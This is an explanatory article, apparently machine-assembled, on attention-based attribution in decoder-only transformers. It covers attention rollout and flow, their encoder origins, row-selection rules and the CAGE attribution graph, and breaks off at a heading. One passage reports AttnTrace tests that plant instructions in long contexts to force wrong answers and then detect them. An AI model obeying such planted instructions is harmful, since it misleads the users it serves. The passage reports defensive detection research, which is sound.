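# Attention-based attribution in decoder-only transformers, and why attention gathers at the final positions

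## What an attribution method asks of a decoder-only transformer

Input attribution scores each piece of a model's input by how much it contributed to a particular output. For a language model, the pieces are usually tokens (words or fragments of words), and the output is usually the next token. Attention-based attribution takes its scores from attention weights, the numbers inside a transformer that set how much each position in the text draws on the others. The model computes these weights anyway, so the scores take little extra computation. It is harder to establish whether they are correct, especially for decoders, the transformers that produce text from left to right, as GPT-style models do. The best-known methods for tracing attention back to the input come from work on encoders, which process a whole text at once.

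### One prompt, from tokens to prediction

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) uses the phrase "the key to the cabinets" to show what a good attribution should find. The verb that follows should be "is", because the subject is "key", even though the nearest noun is plural. Suppose each word is one token, so the prompt has five positions.

A decoder-only model first looks up a vector for each token. Each position then holds one vector, its state, which every layer updates. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a layer as an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. The model predicts the verb at a different position from "key", so "key" can influence that prediction only through attention.

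Inside the attention block, learned matrices turn each state into a query, a key and a value. The score of position i for position j is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by the square root of the vectors' length d:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

The softmax function then turns the scores into weights. It takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so that each query's weights are positive and add up to one. If the query at "key" has a score of 0.405 for "The" and 0 for "key" itself, the exponentials are 1.5 and 1, and the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The block's output at that position is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

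"Key" has no attention weight on "to" because the causal mask lets a position attend only to itself and to earlier positions. In the original transformer, Vaswani et al. (2017, *Attention Is All You Need*) implemented the mask by setting every forbidden score to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its exponential zero. The mask is needed because, during training, a decoder learns to predict every next token of a text in parallel. Without the mask, position 2 could copy the answer from position 3.

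Each layer has several attention heads (Vaswani and colleagues used eight), which run this computation in parallel with different learned matrices. The layer adds their outputs together. Many analyses average the attention weights over the heads to get a single matrix per layer.

The layer adds the attention output to the position's state instead of overwriting it, and then adds the feed-forward output to the result. The path that carries the state past each block unchanged is called the residual connection. It matters for attribution because a position keeps information about its own token even if all its attention goes to other positions.

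After the last layer, a matrix turns the state at the final position into a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. So the model predicts "is" from the state at "cabinets", the only word in the prompt that makes the wrong verb more likely. The chosen token becomes position 6 of the input, and the model predicts the next token from the state there.

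### Reading an attention matrix

The attention weights of one head, or of one layer averaged over heads, form a square matrix. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Query (row) ↓ / Key (column) → | The | key | to | the | cabinets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| key | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| to | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 |
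| cabinets | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Row i holds the attention weights that position i assigns, which sum to one. The weights that position j receives are in column j and have no fixed sum. The causal mask makes a decoder's matrix lower-triangular by setting every entry above the diagonal to zero. The first token, "The", can therefore attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is always one.

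The columns are unequal even before training. Five queries can attend to "The", but only one can attend to "cabinets". Here the first column sums to 2.80 and the last to 0.20, and part of that gap comes from how many queries can attend to each token.

### Where position enters

Apart from the mask, the dot product of a query and a key does not depend on the positions of the two tokens, so models add position information separately. Vaswani and colleagues added a position-dependent vector to each token's embedding before the first layer. Two later schemes instead modify the attention scores in every layer.

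Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, introduced ALiBi, which subtracts from each score a penalty proportional to the distance between query and key:

sᵢⱼ − m(i − j)

The slope m is fixed before training and differs between heads; with eight heads, it ranges from 1/2 to 1/256. If the query at "cabinets" had equal scores for all five tokens before the penalty, a slope of 1/2 would give "cabinets" a weight of 0.43 and "The" a weight of 0.06. With a slope of 1/256, all five weights would stay close to 0.20. Press and colleagues describe the scheme as a bias towards recency.

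*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) describes how rotary position embeddings (RoPE) rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. Their dot product depends on the angles only through the difference between them, so the attention score depends on the content of the two tokens and the distance between them. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) calls RoPE the most common strategy for standard multi-head attention and its grouped-query variant. RoPE changes the attention weights but not the values. This complicates attribution because attention-based methods use those weights as evidence, and a high weight may reflect a token's position as much as its meaning.

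### What counts as a contribution

Saying that a token "contributed" to an output is vague without a way to measure the contribution. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) defines a set of tokens as influential if removing it would substantially affect what the model generates. The simplest way to measure this is to run the model on the full prompt, then again without token j, and take the difference in the probability of the output.

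Removing tokens and measuring how the output changes became the usual test of attribution scores because it requires no theory of how the model works internally. However, it takes an extra run of the model for every token or set of tokens removed, so a score that takes less computation is useful. In this setting, faithfulness means agreement between that score and the measured effect of removal.

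The course notes in Bau Lab's *Week 7* rate token ablation as ground truth but list its unnatural inputs as a drawback. In a decoder, this problem is worst at the end of the prompt. If "cabinets" is deleted from "The key to the cabinets", the model must continue "The key to the", where almost any noun is likelier than "is". The probability of "is" falls sharply, even though a plural noun, if anything, favours "are". Deletion here mostly measures whether a verb can come next. Replacing "cabinets" with "cabinet" isolates the effect of the plural, and would more likely raise the probability of "is". Abnar and Zuidema used a form of replacement on their encoder, swapping each token in turn for UNK, a placeholder for an unknown word, and recording the change in the probability of the correct answer.

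Attribution scores and probability drops come in different units, so researchers often compare only the order in which the two rank the tokens. Spearman's rank correlation does this. It is 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose that "is" has a probability of 0.50 after the full prompt and that deletions produce these (again invented) drops:

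| Token | Weight in the last row | Drop in probability of "is" |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| key | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| to | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| the | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| cabinets | 0.20 | 0.49 |

The coefficient is 1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of tokens and D is the sum of the squared differences between each token's two ranks. Here D is 18, which gives a poor correlation of 0.1. Without "The", the correlation rises to 0.6, because the list is short and this first token's weight is out of proportion to its effect.

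Cohen-Wang and colleagues use Spearman's coefficient in a more demanding way. They delete random sets of passages or tokens, add up the attribution scores of what remains, and check whether these sums rank the deletions in the same order as the model's actual probabilities. They also measure the top-k drop, which is how far the log-probability of the output falls when they delete the k highest-scoring items. A method can do well on this measure by finding the few items that matter most, even if it ranks the rest at random.

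### Whether attention explains a prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested attention weights on text classification, question answering and inference between sentences, mostly using recurrent networks with a single attention layer on top. The weights correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving words out, and for many inputs they could construct a very different set of weights that produced almost the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but disputed the constructed weights, because Jain and Wallace had altered them separately for each input, detached from the parameters that compute them. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to reach similar predictions with different attention, they still found alternatives, but these were less extreme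 and mostly worked badly as word weights for a simpler classifier, where the original weights worked well. They concluded that whether attention counts as explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. Attribution as defined above aims for faithfulness, so the weak correlations, which both papers accept, are the relevant result. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent states already held information from other words, so that a weight on a state was not a weight on the word at that position. On film reviews, the rank correlation with gradients was about 0.37 for the recurrent network and about 0.65 for a simple model that did not mix words before attending to them. Neither paper tested a transformer, but the suspected cause carries over, because a transformer mixes its states again at every layer.

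### What "attention at the final positions" can mean

Three different observations go by this description, and the invented matrix is enough to pull them apart.

One claim is that late tokens receive much attention, which concerns the columns of the matrix. It is false in the matrix above, where "cabinets" receives 0.20, from itself, and "The" and "key" both receive more in the "cabinets" row.

Another is that late tokens receive a high score from attention rollout, which multiplies the matrices of all layers after averaging each with the identity matrix to stand for the residual connection. Take two layers that both have the matrix above. Rollout then gives "cabinets" 0.36 in the last row, the highest score of the five, with "The" at 0.34 and "key" at 0.20. The last token comes out on top although no layer attends to it much, because half of each layer's update counts as the position keeping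 its own state. (A third identical layer would bring it down to 0.22, so depth matters too.)

The remaining sense concerns only where the analyst looks. The prediction comes from the state at the last position, so it is natural to take the last row of attention as the explanation, which makes the last position the readout position. That choice implies nothing about which tokens score highest in the row. For example, *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why models use a word after being told not to, measures attention from the last position at the step where the model commits to a word, averaged over heads. In the cases where the model was most inclined to use the forbidden word, that word's mention in the instruction received almost the same small share of the attention whether the model failed (0.011) or complied (0.012). The paper cautions that attention weights are a routing signal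 and do not directly indicate which information the model uses.

### What an encoder has that a decoder lacks

Abnar and Zuidema developed their methods on a small encoder that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. Three features of that setup made attention easier to interpret.

*Introduction to Transformers* (2023) explains that an encoder's output at any position draws on the entire sequence, whereas a decoder's output at position i draws only on inputs up to i. An encoder's attention matrix is therefore full, with the same number of entries in every column.

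Abnar and Zuidema's encoder also had a classification token, CLS, whose final state feeds the classifier, so its row is the obvious one to read. Because CLS is not a word of the text, the score it receives from itself through the residual connection does not appear in the ranking of the words. A decoder's readout position usually holds a real token such as "cabinets", and the score that token receives from itself looks just like evidence that the word mattered.

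Finally, the encoder gave one label for the whole input. A decoder that generates a hundred-token answer makes a hundred predictions, each with its own row, and the earlier tokens of the answer become part of the input for the later ones.

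## Attention rollout and attention flow, as built for encoders

In the small encoder that Abnar and Zuidema trained, the classification token's attention weights were almost uniform above the third layer in every sentence they plotted. By that depth, each position's state contains so much information from other tokens that attention to a position can't be read as attention to the word there. Attention rollout and attention flow address this by tracing the weights back through all the layers to the input, where each position still holds a single token. Both methods start from the same matrices but combine them differently.

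### One matrix per layer

The starting point is the average of a layer's attention weights over its heads, a matrix W whose rows each sum to one. The residual connection comes next. Abnar and Zuidema write the states leaving a layer as the states entering it plus the attention update:

Vₗ₊₁ = Vₗ + W Vₗ = (W + I) Vₗ

Here I is the identity matrix, in which every position takes everything from itself. The rows of W + I sum to two, and halving them gives the matrix that both methods use:

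A = 0.5W + 0.5I

The factor of one half comes from this rescaling, not from any measurement of the model. Using it means assuming that the attention update matters exactly as much as the state it is added to, in every layer and at every position. In terms of the mixing coefficient λ, A = λW + (1 − λ)I, with λ fixed at 0.5.

Abnar and Zuidema average over heads as a convenient simplification. To study a single head, they use that head's own matrix at the layer of interest and pool the heads in all the layers below, because each layer combines its heads' outputs before passing them on.

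### Rollout: multiply along each path, then add

Rollout multiplies the matrices of all L layers, from the top layer down to the first:

R = A_L × … × A₂ × A₁

Row i of R holds the input tokens' scores for position i in the top layer. For a classifier, we read the row of the classification token, CLS. The current code of PyHealth, a software library for models of health records, follows the same steps. It averages the heads, forms 0.5(A + I), multiplies the matrices through the layers and reads the CLS row. The rows of each matrix sum to one, so the rows of the product do too, and the scores in each row are shares of a fixed total.

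Multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers adds up the contributions of all the paths through them. A path starts at CLS in the top layer, passes through one position in each layer below, and ends at an input token. Rollout treats each attention weight as the proportion of information that passes along that step, multiplies the weights along each path, and adds the products for all paths that end at the same token. For a 20-token sentence in a six-layer model, 3.2 million paths connect CLS at the top to any one input token.

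A two-layer encoder reading CLS and the two words "great film" is small enough to check by hand. The weights are invented.

| Row | Attention to CLS, great, film | After averaging with the identity |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, CLS | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Layer 1, great | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.05, 0.9, 0.05 |
| Layer 1, film | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.7 |
| Layer 2, CLS | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.35, 0.05 |

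Three paths lead from CLS at the top to the input "great", one through each position in the middle. The path through CLS has weight 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, the path through "great" has 0.35 × 0.9 = 0.315, and the path through "film" has 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0075. They add up to a score of 0.3825 for "great". The same calculation gives 0.505 for CLS and 0.1125 for "film", and the three scores total one.

CLS comes out on top even though the layer 2 attention goes mostly to "great". Multiplying out the two brackets explains this:

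(0.5W₂ + 0.5I)(0.5W₁ + 0.5I) = ¼ (W₂W₁ + W₂ + W₁ + I)

Rollout is therefore the average of four cases: information passes through attention in both layers, in layer 2 only, in layer 1 only, or in neither. CLS scores 0.22, 0.2, 0.6 and 1 in these cases, for an average of 0.505. In the last case, which accounts for about half of that score, residual connections carry the token's own state directly to the top. This case has a weight of 1/4 in the average, and the weight halves with every added layer, reaching 1/64 in a six-layer model, although paths that use attention in some or all layers can still lead back to the same token.

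### Flow: how much the pipes can carry

Attention flow uses the same graph but treats each weight in A as the capacity of an edge. An input token's score is the maximum flow between it and CLS in the top layer, given that no edge carries more than its capacity and the flow into each intermediate position equals the flow out.

A path can carry no more than its narrowest pipe, so attention flow takes the minimum of the weights along each path, whereas rollout multiplies them. For "great", the three paths carry 0.1, 0.35 and 0.05, which add up to a score of 0.5.

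| Input token | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| CLS | 0.505 | 0.7 |
| great | 0.383 | 0.5 |
| film | 0.113 | 0.2 |

The flow scores add up to 1.4. Their total isn't fixed, because the method computes each token's maximum flow as if the other tokens were sending nothing. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) make this explicit in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, with a formal construction for encoders. In it, the flow ends at the final state of the classification token, and the source connects to only one input token per run.

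Adding up the capacities of each path's narrowest pipe works here only because no two paths share a pipe. With a third layer, some paths would share one. For example, several could leave CLS through the same pipe of capacity 0.35 and together carry at most 0.35, however wide the pipes further down. The general case therefore needs a maximum-flow algorithm.

The two methods rank the tokens alike in this example, but flow separates them less. "Great" scores 3.4 times as much as "film" under rollout and 2.5 times as much under flow. Abnar and Zuidema saw the same tendency in their plots, where flow spread its weight over a set of much-attended tokens and rollout was more focused. They thought flow, the looser method, might be better, because both methods simplify so much that rollout's strict proportions are not really more accurate.

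### What the two methods cost

Abnar and Zuidema give the computational complexity of rollout as O(d·n²) and that of flow as O(d²·n⁴), where d is the number of layers and n the number of tokens. Doubling the length of the text therefore makes rollout take four times as much computation and flow sixteen times as much. The figure for rollout fits a calculation that carries a single row down through the layers, since ordinary multiplication of the full matrices takes about n³ steps per layer. The figure for flow is the square of the number of edges in the flow network, which is d·n².

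Better algorithms have since brought the theoretical running time of maximum flow close to linear in the number of edges in the attention graph, according to the survey of bounds in *Generalized Attention Flow* (Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, 2025). Even so, the graph is large, with 12 million edges for twelve layers and 1,000 tokens. In that paper's timings on one ten-word sentence, rollout took 0.154 seconds and attention flow took 2.301. Metzger and colleagues suggest shrinking the graph when the computation takes too long, by skipping or averaging inner layers or by merging word fragments such as "predict" and "ed" into one node. They describe these as heuristics, so the faster computation loses some accuracy.

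### The 2020 experiment

Abnar and Zuidema built their encoder for predicting verb number from GPT-2's transformer blocks, without the causal mask. It had 6 layers, 8 heads and states of length 128, and its accuracy was 96%.

For 2,000 test sentences, they compared the scores in the CLS row with the effect of replacing each token with UNK. The table gives the mean Spearman correlation for each layer from which the tracing starts.

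| Layer | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the final layer, whose CLS state the classifier uses, rollout and flow both did far better than raw attention. But raw attention in the first layer, where the positions still hold single words, reached 0.69. In the final layer, the correlations with input gradients (how sensitive the output is to small changes in each token's embedding) were 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow. First-layer raw attention reached 0.53. So tracing helps in the upper layers, but in this model it adds little to what first-layer raw attention already shows, except perhaps for flow on the gradient test.

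The correlation in the first row of the table falls from 0.69 to 0.32, an odd result that matters later for decoders. In layer 1, rollout and flow differ from raw attention only by the added identity matrix. In the CLS row, this halves every weight and raises CLS's own entry, but leaves the order of the words unchanged. If only the words had been ranked, all three methods would have had the same correlation. The drop suggests that the ranking included CLS itself, and that its large self-score from the residual connection was enough to halve the correlation. Some of rollout's improvement with depth may therefore come from this self-score shrinking.

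The results were much weaker on DistilBERT, a compressed version of the BERT encoder, fine-tuned to judge whether sentences from film reviews are positive or negative. Over 100 samples, the final-layer correlations with input gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, with standard deviations of about 0.2. The other model's correlations, also measured against input gradients, were 0.46 to 0.61. Part of the reason may be that sentiment is usually spread over more of the sentence than verb agreement, which depends on one or two nouns, but the experiment does not isolate this effect.

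Abnar and Zuidema also tested both methods on a pre-trained BERT model, using two sentences with a masked pronoun. In "The author talked to Sara about [mask] book", rollout and flow were both consistent with the pronoun to which the model gave a higher probability. In "Mary convinced John of [mask] love", only flow was. Two sentences are too few to choose between the methods.

### Separate flows, or one flow for all tokens

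Later work used game theory to try to justify flow more rigorously. The Shapley value divides a group's payoff among its members by giving each member the average amount that the payoff rises when they join, taken over every order in which the group could assemble. In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) argued that flow scores are Shapley values if the members are tokens in the same layer and the payoff is the total flow. They also argued that rollout scores cannot be Shapley values.

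Their proof assumes that blocking one token leaves the flow through the others unchanged. Metzger and colleagues object that tokens may share limited capacity further along. If two tokens can each send 0.5 to a position that can pass on only 0.5, whichever joins the group first contributes the full 0.5 and the other contributes nothing. They restore the result by defining a group's payoff as the sum of each token's separate maximum flow, and they call the resulting proof trivial. It is trivial because any list of scores consists of Shapley values if a group's payoff is defined as the sum of its members' scores. Rollout scores are therefore Shapley values in the same sense.

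Azarkhalili and Libbrecht raise a different problem. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky compute one flow for the whole graph and measure how much passes through each token, but a graph can have many maximum flows. In the "great film" example, if all three inputs share a single run, the total is always 1.0, but CLS, "great" and "film" could receive 0.7, 0.3 and 0, or 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The top token differs between these two maximum flows. This does not affect the scores of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 above, because every maximum flow between the same endpoints has the same size.

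The remedy in generalized attention flow is a penalty that grows without limit as the flow in any pipe approaches zero or the pipe's capacity:

−μ Σₑ [log fₑ + log(uₑ − fₑ)]

The sum runs over all pipes e, with flow fₑ and capacity uₑ, and μ is a small positive number. This term gives the problem exactly one solution, so the scores are reproducible. The solution is close to a maximum flow because μ is small. But the choice among possible routes depends on the penalty, not on anything in the model. The Shapley guarantee is also limited in all these versions, because the payoff is always an amount of attention flow, not the model's output.

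### Generalized attention flow in practice

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht also allow the capacities to be the attention weights, the positive part of their gradients with respect to the output, or the positive part of weight times gradient. They tested these on BERT classifiers for five datasets by masking the highest-scoring 10% to 90% of tokens in steps of 10%. The table gives the average fall in the probability of the predicted label, so larger values are better.

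| Dataset | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow, weights only | Flow, weight × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.348 | 0.322 | 0.371 | 0.427 |
| IMDB | 0.329 | 0.354 | 0.313 | 0.498 |
| Yelp | 0.383 | 0.260 | 0.398 | 0.429 |
| Amazon | 0.353 | 0.304 | 0.388 | 0.439 |
| AG News | 0.301 | 0.249 | 0.352 | 0.398 |

Rollout does worse than raw attention on four of the five datasets, which is hard to reconcile with the large advantage it had in 2020. Flow with plain weights beats raw attention on four datasets, by modest margins. Most of the improvement in the last column comes from the gradients, since the flow computation is the same as in the column before it. The weight-times-gradient version scored best of all the methods tested on every dataset except Yelp, where two others beat it. Its lead over the next best method was only 0.005 on Amazon and 0.002 on AG News.

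In *PR-XAI*, Azarkhalili, Li and Libbrecht (2026) present a successor method that keeps the three choices of weights but replaces maximum flow with PageRank. They run this algorithm, originally used to rank web pages, on a graph of the attention layers. They note that the field has not yet settled which graph algorithm suits attention best. Both methods are for encoders only.

### What rollout and flow leave out

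The equation Vₗ₊₁ = (W + I) Vₗ heavily simplifies a layer. A real attention block adds up value vectors, not states. If the value vector for "film" were close to zero, a weight of 0.7 on "film" would contribute almost nothing, but both methods would still count the weight in full.

The equation also omits the feed-forward block and layer normalisation. Layer normalisation rescales the vectors inside each layer, which changes the size of the attention update relative to the state it is added to. The equal split between W and I does not account for this change.

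Finally, neither method explains a particular output. The scores come from the attention weights alone, so they are the same whether one asks why the model favoured "is" or why it did not favour "are". PyHealth's rollout function accepts a target class only to match the interface of other methods, and ignores it. The scores are also never negative. In a sentence beginning "the article on", with "systems" as the last noun before the verb, Abnar and Zuidema found that both methods gave high scores to "article" and "systems". The model correctly predicted a singular verb, but the scores do not show that "article" supported that prediction while "systems" worked against it.

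### The warning about decoders

Abnar and Zuidema called their methods independent of task and architecture, but they had analysed only encoders. They wrote that in a decoder, the causal mask naturally directs more attention to the initial tokens, so both rollout and flow will be biased towards them. They therefore recommended normalising by the receptive field of attention, the set of positions that each position can attend to, before applying either method to a decoder. They gave no formula for this and did not test it. Metzger and colleagues later proposed a formula for flow.

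## Which positions to read and how to combine them

A decoder makes a new prediction at every position and has no CLS row. To apply raw attention, rollout or flow to a decoder, we have to choose which rows to read and, if the response is longer than one token, how to combine them.

### The off-by-one rule

A decoder predicts the token at position n from the state at position n − 1, so the row to read for that token is row n − 1. Suppose the model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "is missing". The three rows below are the last row of the earlier invented matrix and two more.

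| Row | The | key | to | the | cabinets | is | missing | Predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, cabinets | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | is |
| 6, is | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 | missing |
| 7, missing | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | the next token |

Row 5 shows the attention the model used to choose "is". The model used row 6, at the position of "is", to choose the next word, "missing". A quarter of row 6's attention falls on "is", which was not yet in the input when the model chose it. The weight on "cabinets" also drops, from 0.20 in row 5 to 0.10 in row 6.

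For a prompt of P tokens and a response that ends at position T, the correct rows to read are P to T − 1. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) follows this rule and takes the first generated token's scores from the last prompt position. The formula in *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the response tokens' own rows, P + 1 to T. This omits the row that predicts the first response token and adds one that predicts whatever follows the response. The error hardly matters for a 200-token response, where the two sets share 199 rows, but they share none for a one-token answer.

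### One pass gives every row

The causal mask makes row i depend only on tokens 1 to i, so adding later tokens does not change it. We can therefore run the model once over the prompt plus the finished response and read off rows P to T − 1, which match the rows from generation apart from rounding. This also works for rollout, because its matrices are lower-triangular. Row i of their product involves only the first i positions, so a single product contains the scores for every response token. Feeding in the original token IDs is safer than re-tokenizing the decoded text, because the tokenizer may split the text differently and shift the rows.

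A single pass also works on text that another model wrote. Wang and colleagues looked for malicious instructions hidden in long contexts, including contexts given to closed models whose attention weights are not available. For these, they ran Llama-3.1-8B over the context and the closed model's response. With GPT-5's responses, they found 92% of the malicious passages, and 68% of the passages they flagged were malicious. The results were almost the same with Llama's own responses (93% and 69%). This method is useful for finding the instruction, but it doesn't use GPT-5's own attention, so it is weak evidence of how GPT-5 arrived at its response.

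### Four choices of rows

In the table, W is the attention matrix. The same formulas apply to the rollout matrix R.

| Rows read | Score of token j | Use | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt position | W_P,ⱼ | One-token answers | Covers only the first response token |
| Mean over the response | Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ / (T − P), for i from P to T − 1 | Finding the passages behind an answer | Gives filler words as much say as the words that carry the answer |
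| Mean over all positions | Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ / T, for i from 1 to T | Describing how a model processes a text | Gives early tokens more rows in which to be counted |
| One map per step | W_t−1,ⱼ for each response token t | Seeing which part of an answer draws on which source | Produces as many maps as there are response tokens |

The last prompt position is the right choice when the answer is a single token, such as "is" or "are", or a letter in a multiple-choice test. In a longer answer the first token is often "The" or "Sure", and its row may have little to do with the content that follows. (Which token's probability or logit to explain is a further choice.)

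Averaging over the response covers the whole answer, and no prompt token gains an advantage from being visible to more rows, since every row in the average can see all of them. Wang and colleagues scored passages by averaging attention over all heads, layers and response tokens, and over the tokens of each passage. They planted five copies of an instruction to give a particular wrong answer in contexts averaging more than 10,000 words, cut the contexts into 100-word passages, and picked the five highest-scoring passages. On three datasets, between 72% and 81% of the picks were malicious, and the calculation took two to three seconds. The simplest removal test, which removes one passage at a time and measures the drop in the response's probability, took three to eight minutes and reached only 17% to 21%, probably because removing one copy of the instruction leaves four others that have the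 same effect. However, a planted command is easier to find than the ordinary sentences behind an ordinary answer.

AttnTrace improves on the plain average by scoring each passage on only its five most-attended tokens. It also repeats the calculation on 30 random subsets of the passages, because passages that support the same response split the attention. With both changes, 96% to 99% of the passages it picked were malicious, and the process took 19 to 44 seconds. In a related test with three planted copies, removing the five passages it picked cut the attack's success rate from 77% to 1%, so those passages did affect the output.

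Computing a separate map for each generated token avoids averaging. Lan and colleagues did this for Llama-3.1-8B and tested how well the maps ranked the answer words in 350 passages from a question-answering dataset. A perfect ranking would score 1. Their method scored 0.60, rollout 0.15 and random scoring 0.11. But for each question they kept the best score from any generated token's map. Someone who doesn't already know the answer can't choose the map that way, so these figures are an upper limit on what a reader of the maps would get.

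### Averages over all positions

The causal mask biases the mean over all positions toward early tokens, because more queries can see them. If every query in a 1,000-token text spread its attention evenly over the tokens it could see, the first token would receive a total of 7.49 and the last 0.001. In the example above, the mean over all positions gives "The" a score of 0.50 and "cabinets" 0.05, while the mean over the response gives them 0.325 and 0.15.

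The same problem came up in work on cache eviction, which saves memory by discarding the stored keys and values of tokens that later queries probably won't need. Some eviction methods rank tokens by the total attention they have received so far. *AhaKV* (2025) proves that, under simplifying assumptions, the expected total falls steadily with position, and its method sums only the nearest r rows. Jo and Shin's 2024 method, as described in the survey *Cognitive Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), repeatedly multiplies older attention scores by a "forgetting factor", so the extra rows count for less. *Evict3R* (2025) instead keeps all the rows and corrects for position by adjusting for the number of rows and the length of each.

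A more basic objection to using this average for attribution is that the rows before the last prompt position are the same whatever the model answers. With a 1,000-token prompt and a 50-token response, about 95% of the rows in the average were fixed before the model produced its first token, so the average contains very little information about that particular response.

What it does capture is largely a property of the text, according to the broadest study of such averages so far. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, define the marginal attention of token j in one head as

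mⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ ωⱼ Wᵢⱼ

The sum runs over all n positions, and ωⱼ is the size of the vector that the head writes from token j. They summed the scores over the heads and rescaled them to total one, using 67 open models and 850 documents from 17 kinds of text. To compare models with different tokenizers, they spread each token's score over its characters. They then subtracted the average score at each of 50 relative positions, so that a shared tilt toward early tokens could not make two models look alike.

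After this subtraction, the rank correlation between one model and the consensus of the other 66 averaged 0.87, compared with 0.02 against the consensus for a different document. Leaving out the weights ω lowered the 0.87 only to 0.86. Ten copies of one small model that differed only in random seed reached 0.94 on the same comparison, which is a realistic ceiling. This agreement between models may explain why Llama's attention was such a good stand-in for GPT-5's in the AttnTrace test, although Wang and colleagues averaged over the response rather than over every position.

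Agreement between models does not show that the scores are right, since the models could share a bias. Maiorca and colleagues therefore compared marginal attention with the Jacobian, which measures how much the output logits at every position change when an input embedding changes slightly. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the correlation over 85 documents was 0.64, or 0.53 without the weights. So the average carries information about influence on predictions throughout a document, without singling out any response.

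Their cache experiments suggest that the choice of rows matters a great deal. They used attention to decide how much of the cache each head should keep. When they read the attention while the model repeated the document in a second pass, Qwen3-8B scored 91.8 on a long-context benchmark with its cache cut to an eighth, compared with 72.8 for the same token scores under a standard budget. A budget based on all positions of the first reading did worse than the standard one. This experiment was about heads, not tokens, but like the objection above, it suggests that the useful rows are those where the model is using the text to produce something.

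### Influence that passes through the response

Row 6 in the example puts 0.25 of its attention on "is", a token that the model itself had just produced. If we report only the prompt columns, that quarter disappears, along with whatever led the model to choose "is". The loss is larger when a model reasons in steps. Suppose the prompt contains three sentences:

1. Ana has six apples.
2. Ben has four apples.
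3. They share all the apples equally.

The model writes a total, "Together they have ten apples", and then an answer, "Each gets five". Suppose the total draws equally on sentences 1 and 2 of the prompt, and the answer places 0.05 of its attention on each of those sentences, 0.40 on sentence 3 and 0.50 on the total. If we read only the prompt columns, the numbers of apples look almost irrelevant to the answer.

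Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, call this practice row attribution and propose CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations) to replace it. CAGE can start from any method that scores earlier tokens or sentences. It puts the scores in a matrix G, where row t holds the direct influence of everything earlier on generated item t. It sets negative scores to zero and divides each row by its sum. The rows for the prompt are all zero. (If the scores are attention weights, the off-by-one rule still applies, and row t of G is row t − 1 of the attention matrix.) The total influence is then

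C = G + G² + G³ + … = G(I − G)⁻¹

G holds direct influence, G² adds the paths through one generated item, G³ adds those through two, and so on. The series ends because no item depends on later text. It can also be pictured as a random walk that starts at the answer and steps back to earlier items with the probabilities in G until it reaches the prompt. A prompt sentence's score is the probability that the walk ends there, so the prompt scores add up to one. In the apple example, sentences 1 and 2 each get 0.05 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.30, and sentence 3 stays at 0.40.

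Walker and Ewetz also write the score for one item as its direct row plus a single sum over earlier items. Read literally, that sum uses the original rows, so it covers only paths through one generated item, while the matrix formula covers all paths.

Lan and colleagues handle the same problem with less computation. They take the attention that goes to earlier response tokens and spread it evenly over the prompt, which preserves the amount of attention but not where it came from. In the apple example, this would add about 0.17 to each of the three sentences, including sentence 3, which had nothing to do with the total.

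CAGE is still needed with rollout. Rollout follows paths through the states at response positions. Some of these paths lead back to the prompt, but others end at a response token as an input. Decoding selects that token from the model's output probabilities and feeds it back in, and no attention matrix contains that step. CAGE passes on the share of the score that ends at such tokens.

### What CAGE gained in tests

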